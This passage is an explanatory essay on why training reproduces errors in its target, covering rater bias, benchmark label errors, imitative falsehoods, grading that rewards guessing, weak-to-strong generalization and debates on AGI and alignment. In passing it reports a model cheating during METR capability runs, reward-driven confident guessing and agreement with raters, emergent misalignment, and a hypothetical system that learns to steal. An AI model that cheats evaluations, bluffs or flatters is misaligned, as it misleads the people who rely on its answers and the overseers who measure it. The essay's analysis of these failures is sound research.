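The same inequality applies to any function that training produces. If the learned function is within ε of the training target, it is at least ‖t − f‖ − ε away from the intended function. More units, more data and better optimisation reduce ε but do not change ‖t − f‖.

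A universal class also contains networks arbitrarily close to f. But under squared loss, the expected loss of f is ‖t − f‖² above the minimum, so a procedure that gets close enough to the minimum will return a different function. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes a similar point about complex systems, saying that the theorem does not show that the right function for them can be "learned or even specified".

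### Raters who are too generous

Suppose raters score items whose true quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They score items accurately up to x = 0.5 but add 0.2 to the score of every item above that. The intended function is f(x) = x, but the training target t(x) is x up to 0.5 and x + 0.2 above it.

The two differ by 0.2 on half of the inputs, so the target error is the square root of ½ × 0.04, or 0.141. Wide networks approach this distance from the intended function. (The target jumps at 0.5, so they approach it in mean-square error but not uniformly.)

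The best-fitting straight line is 1.3x − 0.05, because the raters' extra points add 0.3 to the slope and the average label is 0.6. This line differs from the intended function by 0.3x − 0.05, which has a mean square of 0.0175. Its distance from the intended function is therefore √0.0175 ≈ 0.132, which is smaller than the distance for the function that ever larger networks approach.

Held-out data labelled by the same raters would not reveal this. On such data, the line's expected loss is 0.0025 higher than a very wide network's, so anyone who follows the usual practice of keeping the model with the lowest held-out loss will choose the network.

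| Class | Distance from best fit to training target | Distance from best fit to intended function |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.379 | 0.306 |
| Straight lines | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Cubic polynomials | 0.038 | 0.136 |
| Universal limit | 0 | 0.141 |

The pattern follows from geometry. Each of the first three classes is linear, which means that sums and multiples of its members also belong to it. Under squared loss, the best fit from a linear class is a projection, like the foot of a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. Write P for this projection and e = t − f for the labelling error. Since t = f + e, the best fit is Pf + Pe. It differs from f by two parts, Pe, which lies in the class, and f − Pf, which is perpendicular to the class. By Pythagoras,

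‖best fit − f‖² = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

The first term measures how badly the class approximates the intended function, and the second measures how much of the labelling error the class can reproduce. As the class grows, the first term cannot increase and the second cannot decrease.

Straight lines already contain f(x) = x, so the first term is zero and enlarging the class further cannot help. Going from constants to lines helps because constants approximate x poorly. Enlarging the class beyond lines can also help when the intended function is not a line. For example, if the intended function is the V-shaped |2x − 1| and the raters make the same mistake as before, the two terms for straight lines are 0.0833 and 0.0175, which give a distance of 0.318. The distance for wide networks again approaches 0.141.

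A limited class of functions helps against labeling errors only if it cannot represent them. If the raters had added 0.2 to every item's rating, even a constant function could represent the error, so the best line would be exactly as far off as the largest network.

Unlike networks whose hidden units are fixed in advance, ordinary networks of a given width do not form a linear class, so the argument above establishes only the limit for them. It does not show that a narrower network is always closer to the intended function.

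### Random and systematic label errors

Some labelling errors average out. If the raters had added or subtracted 0.2 with equal probability, the average label for an item of quality x would still be x, and the target error would be zero.

Classifiers tolerate even more label noise. Suppose there are ten classes and half of all labels are replaced with a class drawn at random from the ten. The right class keeps the untouched half and receives a tenth of the rest, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, while each wrong class has 0.05. The best fit still ranks the right class first. With 90% of the labels replaced, the right class would have 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The probabilities are wrong, though. With half the labels replaced, the best fit reports 55% confidence even for an unambiguous image. This result concerns the training target, and a large network fitted to a finite sample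 can still memorise the random labels.

Systematic errors concentrate on particular wrong answers. If annotators label 60% of the tigers in a group of similar photographs as cheetahs, the training target gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 there, and a perfectly trained classifier's top prediction is wrong for every tiger in the group. A 60% rate of systematic error harms the top prediction more than a 90% rate of random error.

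With numerical labels, the choice of loss can determine whether labeling errors change the specified function. Suppose the correct value for some input is 20, but a typist has added an extra zero to one in 20 of its labels. The mean label, which minimizes squared loss, is then 29, while the median, which minimizes absolute loss, is still 20. Changing the loss in this way does not help with the generous raters, because they all make the same mistake on the same items, which shifts the mean and the median together.

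### Label errors in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used data sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged suspicious cases. Five paid workers reviewed each example selected from these, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

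They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). In the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or nearly 6%. Experts also checked a random sample of the images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a total closer to 20%. In more than half of those cases, though, the given label was right but a second label also fitted.

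The researchers then compared 34 trained models on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the models' ranking on the whole test set essentially unchanged. The ranking changed substantially only on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On these images, the correction moved NASNet, a large model, from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a small one, from last to first.

Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because a prediction cannot match both the wrong label and the right one. The selection may also have favoured some models, since the proposed corrections came from the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. ResNet-50 rose to second place.

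Arithmetic does not explain why the strongest models matched the wrong labels most often on images outside their training data. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models capture regularities in the annotators' mistakes, which is how the second term of the projection formula behaves when the function class grows. They also suggest that designers had tuned the newer architectures on the same flawed test labels. The study does not separate these causes.

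The effect is also too small to mislead anyone who ranks models on ImageNet as it stands, but it would start to matter in noisier data. The researchers simulated this by removing correctly labelled images, which raised the share of correctable errors from 2.9%. Once the share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

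### False answers that match the training text

For a language model trained on web text, the labels are whatever people wrote next. Where people often repeat a falsehood, the training target includes it too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call the resulting false answers "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories.

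One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the human baseline, which was one person answering a sample of 250. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Approximation and estimation errors should shrink as models and data grow, so a failure that gets worse with size is consistent with target error.

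One reason to be careful with this result is that Lin and colleagues tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which was bound to lower its score. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the same trend appears in other model families, which had not been used to filter the questions. Lin and colleagues also turned a set of the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions does not explain the original result.

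The other reason is that evasive answers count as truthful, and small models gave less informative answers, which helped their scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse when choosing among fixed answers, although no model did significantly better than chance on that version.

If the problem lies in the training target, changing the target should help more than adding parameters. Lin and colleagues predicted this, and later results are consistent with it. Newer models that combined imitation with other methods, such as feedback from human raters, scored higher on their benchmark, though still well below the human baseline at the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several such methods that reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' output.

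### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models also give false answers that don't repeat a popular misconception, and these have different causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

They argue that such errors begin with the sample rather than the target. Even if the training text contains no errors, a model trained only to match it should invent answers at a rate at least about equal to the fraction of facts of that kind that appear just once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that matched the text distribution exactly would not make these errors, so they are mainly estimation error in the terms used here.

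Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

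They propose to state a confidence threshold c in the question and to deduct c/(1 − c) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than c. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2).

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show those results with different penalties applied.

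| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, but it is far worse under any substantial penalty for wrong answers, and a model that refused every question would then beat both. The two-point difference in accuracy is smaller than the share of flawed test questions, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates at about 3%.

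Benchmark scores do not usually enter the training loss, so they affect training less directly than in the rater example, through developers choosing methods and models that score well. Kalai and colleagues support this link with reasoning and their survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect. They also leave out errors that depend on facts absent from the prompt, such as whether a question about phones meant land lines. No function of the input can avoid such errors every time.

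Scoring rules can affect measurements of capability just as strongly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

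Human ratings enter training more directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also favour answers that agree with them.

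Maximising a learned reward can amplify biases in the raters' preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure". An ideal reward model assigns that preference a probability of 0.6. A language model that maximises the predicted reward will then give the confident answer every time, rather than 60% of the time.

### Students that outperform their labels

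Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that strong language models trained on a weaker model's answers regularly did better than the weaker model. This seems to contradict the argument so far, that better training makes a model copy its labels more closely, mistakes included.

They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

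(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. A student that only copied the weak model would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which answers human raters prefer, the task that matters most for current training methods.

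This is the best evidence that flawed labels need not produce an equally flawed model. It doesn't conflict with the limit theorem, because the students had not completely fitted their labels. Burns and colleagues say that with infinite data, a student simply trained on the weak labels should imitate them perfectly, and so do no better than the labels.

Their measurements show this starting to happen. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment raised the recovered share on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but they could identify that moment only by checking against correct labels. The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes.

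The projection formula gives a simple case of the effect, with the raters as the teacher and the best straight line as the student. The teacher's mean-square error is 0.02 and the student's is 0.0175. The difference, 0.0025, equals the mean-square disagreement between student and teacher. A student from a wider class of functions can match the teacher more closely, so the disagreement shrinks and its advantage over the teacher disappears.

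More general theorems take a similar form. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves for regression that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, and recommends against training too long on weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier theory that attributes the gain to the student's inability to fit the teacher's mistakes. It criticizes this theory for often being abstract and not guaranteeing that gradient-based training will achieve the gain.

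Stopping training early can have the same effect as limiting the function class. In a very wide network, the unlearned part of each pattern shrinks as e^(−λT), where T is training time and λ is the rate at which that pattern is learned. If the wanted function has λ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes have λ = 0.01, then at T = 5 the student has learned 99% of the wanted function and 5% of the mistakes. By T = 500, it has learned 99% of the mistakes too.

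*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks with random, fixed hidden units, where the student trains by gradient flow. In the best case, which depends on when training stops, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. This result is for ReLU units and a target that is a single wave-like pattern on a sphere, and it depends on an assumption about the random features. At other stopping times the gain can be smaller, or there may be none.

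A student can fit every label it receives and still improve on its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any advantage, such as greater capacity or early stopping, to do this. In its first setting, the teacher and student use the same class of linear models, and the student trains to convergence on a limited number of new inputs that the teacher has labelled.

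For example, in a linear model with two weights, the correct weights might be (1, 0) and the teacher's (1, 0.3). The student sees one input, (2, 0.2), which the teacher labels 2.06. Many weight vectors fit this label exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, about (1.02, 0.10), which is much closer to the correct weights than the teacher's vector is. Fitting a second label from the teacher, for an input in a different direction, would force the student to copy the teacher exactly. The student can therefore fit its training labels perfectly without learning the teacher's whole function, and its outputs on other inputs then depend on its inductive bias.

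In Burns and colleagues' experiments, most of that bias presumably came from pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text. They strengthened the bias by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

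The extra term changes which function the loss specifies. In a simplified version, half of the loss comes from the teacher's label and half from the student's own top choice. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3. If the student ranks B first, the combined target for B is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65, so B stays first. If it ranks A first, the target for A is 0.85, so A stays first. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the student learned before. The method therefore works only where pretraining already favours the right answer, and Burns and colleagues found that it did not help in every setting.

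They also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This looks like the opposite of the ImageNet result, where the strongest models matched wrong labels most often. A plausible reason is that the ImageNet models learned their task from over a million labels, whereas these students were already extensively pretrained and saw comparatively few labels. Training longer on more weak labels might well reverse the pattern.

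*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the inputs change. It treats the problem as deciding which labels to trust, which requires some information beyond the labels themselves.

It may be harder to train a model to surpass human supervisors than to surpass a smaller language model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think and write, which could make human mistakes easy to imitate. The student models in their experiments had little reason to have learned how a smaller model errs. TruthfulQA gives some support to the warning, since the falsehoods it tests for came from people and larger models usually repeated them more often.

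## What arguments about AI infer from universality

Universal approximation theorems cover only one of the four errors that separate a trained network from the function its designers wanted. People still cite the theorems, or the limits of what they guarantee, in arguments about whether machines will match human intelligence and whether developers can control what they train.

### From approximation to intelligence

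Landgrebe and Smith attribute the optimistic argument to "NN-connectionists", and reject it. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. For every function and every tolerance, some neural network comes within that tolerance of it.
3. So some neural network behaves almost exactly as an intelligent person does.
4. So if engineers make networks large enough, the networks will be intelligent.

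Step 2 is true for continuous functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, which leaves the question of whether human behaviour is such a function.

A person's answer depends on earlier experience as well as the latest question, so the input has to include that history. The history has no fixed length, but the classical theorems require a fixed number of inputs. For written conversation, a length limit solves this problem. With 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. This set is finite, and every function on a finite set of points is continuous. People also answer the same question differently on different days, but the function can output a probability for each possible answer, much as language models do for the next token.

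Behaviour in the physical world fits the theorems less well, because camera signals vary continuously while actions can change abruptly. If a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some exact distance, the behaviour jumps at that distance, and the theorems guarantee a close approximation on all but a tiny share of inputs rather than on every input.

Landgrebe and Smith make the deeper objection that living things face open, shifting domains, and that a stable mapping from inputs to outputs may not exist. Including history in the input answers part of this, since someone who changes their mind can still be following a fixed function of everything they have experienced. But the inputs must then include histories that nobody has lived through yet. The theorem covers such a set of inputs once we fix its limits, but the available data do not include those histories.

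With these adjustments, step 3 is plausible but uninformative, because the same reasoning shows that some polynomial, or some enormous table, also behaves like an intelligent person. Step 4 does not follow. A network that could imitate a person could also fit random labels, and adding units increases the range of functions it could compute without determining which of them training will select.

Some defenders base the argument on physics instead. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle states that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could reproduce what it does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with their environment. This is a good objection to building AI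 by simulating a brain particle by particle, but developers of neural networks fit behaviour instead, so they don't need that information. The principle supports only step 3, so the case for step 4 has to come from evidence about what trained networks do.

### From a missing guarantee to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They accept that networks have enough representational capacity, and argue from the statistics of learning:

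1. Learning theory guarantees accuracy on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.
2. Human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the two distributions always differ.
3. Low training and test error therefore guarantees nothing about future performance.
4. So no machine will ever reach general intelligence.

A process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble taken from Ole Peters that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical player has about half a percent of the starting amount left.

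The gamble also shows why step 2 does not rule out learning. Every round follows the same rule, which turns wealth w into either 1.5w or 0.6w. Someone who infers this rule from the first 20 rounds can predict later rounds as well as anyone could, even after wealth has fallen far below every level in the data. A table of the wealth levels seen so far would be useless by then. Success under a changing distribution therefore depends on whether the learner's inductive bias leads it to infer a rule that still holds.

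Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because these lack recurrent patterns. So their argument depends on human behaviour having too few patterns to learn, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish that.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is also invalid, because a system can succeed without a theorem that guarantees its success. The human brain is an example. It learns from finite experience in the same changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that it copes, although no theorem guarantees that it will. They would answer that the brain does not work by means of a mathematical model and that nobody can construct a model of everything it does. This is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They point out that intoxication impairs behaviour even though it disturbs only part of the brain's processes. That shows how easily a brain can be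 disrupted, but it does not show that a system built differently would need all the same processes.

They also predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is already false. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, describes a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113. It was trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it answered nearly all of the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs correctly. A fairer reading of the prediction is that machines will fail in new kinds of situation, and this experiment does not test that.

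Landgrebe and Smith use benchmarks to assess the performance of current models. Leading models scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after finding flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which used code that was not public, when it was released in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also deliberately harder. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified also have opposing effects, since prior exposure to solutions raises scores and tests that reject correct programs lower them.

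They reasonably conclude that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible. They also describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, the 11.3 hours mentioned earlier, corresponds to more than a working day for a skilled person. Results like these count against the idea that changing, open-ended work has too little regularity for a machine to learn anything useful, though they do not refute a claim about what machines can never do.

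### The intractability theorem

A more formal argument comes from cognitive science. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. The learner can draw examples of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. It must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than a given limit, such that

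probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, where n is the size of the problem. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², the algorithm needs to succeed only 1.0001% of the time.

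The proof starts from another problem that complexity theorists know to be intractable. Someone provides random strings with yes-or-no labels and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem. We could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance by the required margin, a perfect program would have to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

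Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the meaning of D changes from the distribution of human situations and behaviours in the informal argument to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns all such distributions, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones to learn.

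Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by replacing human behaviour with image recognition on ImageNet. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so it would also imply that learning to classify these images is intractable, although networks have learned to do it. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a single hidden unit can compute.

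A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so records of human behaviour include the outputs of algorithms that are hard to learn, such as cryptographic hash functions (which scramble their input irreversibly). Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this without pen and paper, because working memory is limited. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as it did for parity when training supplied the intermediate results. Without those steps, the task may no longer be a sensible test of intelligence, since we would not call a machine unintelligent for failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

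Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their idealised conditions make the problem easier than the real one, so building human-like AI must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they removed some real difficulties but may have added a larger one by demanding success on every distribution. A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, states the theorem more cautiously: learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical learning always involves assumptions of this kind, such as the choice of convolution for photographs.

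Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof, but he says that he has not shown human-like behaviour to be learnable, and that good inductive biases for it may never be found. Like the other worst-case hardness results, the theorem leaves open how hard this particular problem is.

### The dispute about what training produces

People who agree that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous also disagree about what follows from a fact closely related to universality, that many functions fit the same data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, describe modern AI systems as grown rather than designed. Their defenders argue roughly that very many different systems would behave properly in training, and that most of them are not what the programmers had in mind. Because developers cannot tell these systems apart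 by testing, the argument goes, they should expect to get something they did not want.

The programmer Zack Davis also thinks the situation is dangerous but rejects this argument. He describes deep learning as function approximation, in which developers supply input–output pairs and training fits a function to them. In his view, the data largely determine the result, because training favours simple functions among those that fit. He argues that if the outcome were close to arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why developers can turn a text predictor into a fairly obedient assistant by rewarding the answers they approve of. He expects trouble mainly when developers specify the wrong function. For example, a system trained to increase a bank balance could learn to steal, which would be generalising just as its training implied.

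The defenders accept that the preference for simple functions is real, but reply that nobody knows which data would make the desired behaviour the simplest fit, and that a function can be simple for a network yet look bizarre to people. They also place the burden of proof on whoever builds the system. Davis largely agrees that nobody knows how to specify human values fully, and that people will not be able to inspect the data once AI systems train one another at great speed. He objects that this is an argument about choosing data, and that counting the functions that fit the data does not support it.

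A small example separates the two disagreements. Suppose four functions are consistent with the training data, but only one is the intended function. Suppose also that training returns one of the four 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If the function it usually returns is the intended one, training fails 3% of the time. Otherwise, it fails 99% of the time. Three quarters of the candidates are wrong in both cases, so we cannot work out how likely failure is by counting them. We need to know how strongly training concentrates on a few functions, and whether the intended one is among them.

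On the first question, Davis cites findings that researchers can connect the weights from separate training runs by paths of low loss, and that separately trained models develop similar internal representations. These findings are evidence of regularity, but low loss along a path does not mean the networks give the same outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The 50 image classifiers trained with different random seeds, for example, did not do equally well on corrupted images. On the second question, emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, because training on insecure code moved models towards a broad rule that hardly anyone would have guessed from the code.

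Universality supports neither side, because a large enough network can approximate the intended function, the unwanted ones and everything in between. The theorems don't establish how often training produces each.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that progress on alignment requires understanding how patterns in data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations. They worry that models may learn simple but unintended solutions. This could happen even if the intended behaviour were the unique best fit, which is a difficulty for Davis's emphasis on data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers trained on a regression task first approached a simple solution that generalised and later moved to a more complex one that memorised. The simpler solution was better in this case, so the experiment shows that training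 can switch between solutions but not that simplicity is harmful.

They consider two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They answer that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and temperatures and accidents began to happen. The comparison makes their position plausible but does not prove it, because current methods might improve enough before systems reach such extremes. The second objection is that large networks may be too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside language models, but admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

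### Why universality does not explain success

Polynomials are universal too, so universality cannot explain why neural networks succeed where polynomials fail. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory, notes that lookup tables are also universal and argues that a useful theory must restrict the class of target functions. On this view, explaining what is special about networks also requires explaining what is special about the functions they are used to learn.

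The curse of dimensionality shows why a restriction is necessary. *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites the classical bound for approximating every function of d inputs with r derivatives to within ε. This requires at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters if the parameters depend continuously on the target function. For an image with a million pixels, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the bound is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ parameters. The faster rate that some deep ReLU networks achieve would only halve the exponent. Real image classifiers work with far fewer parameters, so the functions they learn cannot be typical of the hardest functions in that class.

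One proposal is that real targets are compositional, meaning they consist of simple functions applied one after another, each with only a few inputs. For an arbitrary function with 20 inputs and two derivatives, the formula gives 10²⁰ parameters at an error of 0.01. If the target instead combines its inputs two at a time in a tree, it has 19 pieces with two inputs each, and the same formula gives 100 parameters per piece, or 1,900 in total. This estimate ignores constant factors and the way errors build up from piece to piece. A deep network can follow the structure of the tree layer by layer.

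Smoothness is a rival proposal, since networks often learn low frequencies first. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out two weaknesses. The preference for low frequencies depends on the activation function, and replacing ReLU with a hat-shaped function can remove it and even improve results on some image tasks. The preference also appears in shallow networks, so it cannot explain the advantage of depth.

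Any such restriction risks being circular if "natural" functions turn out to be whatever networks happen to learn. Looking inside trained networks provides some independent evidence. According to *Deep learning as program synthesis*, researchers found a unit for dog heads in an image classifier that combined the outputs of earlier units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The transformer that learned modular addition represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. It scored each possible answer c for the sum of a and b using terms of the form

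cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number. These terms all reach their maximum when c is the correct answer. The network had already fitted its training data almost perfectly by memorising, so neither its capacity nor the training loss alone explains why it moved to this method. The essay presents the general idea, that deep learning searches for simple programs, as a hypothesis, and admits that results this clear are rare.

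*Position* (2025) makes the compositional proposal more precise by arguing that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse, meaning that it consists of a small number of pieces that each depend on few inputs. This would explain how networks can represent so many practical targets without exponential size. But a theory of why training succeeds will need a narrower class than the efficiently computable functions, because some of them are very hard to learn. The parity of 40 bits is a chain of 39 two-bit parities, yet gradient descent cannot practically learn it from labels alone if the relevant bits are hidden among many others. Cryptographic hash functions are also efficient to compute, and their designers try to make them impossible to learn from examples. *Position* accepts that important questions about learnability and optimisation remain open.
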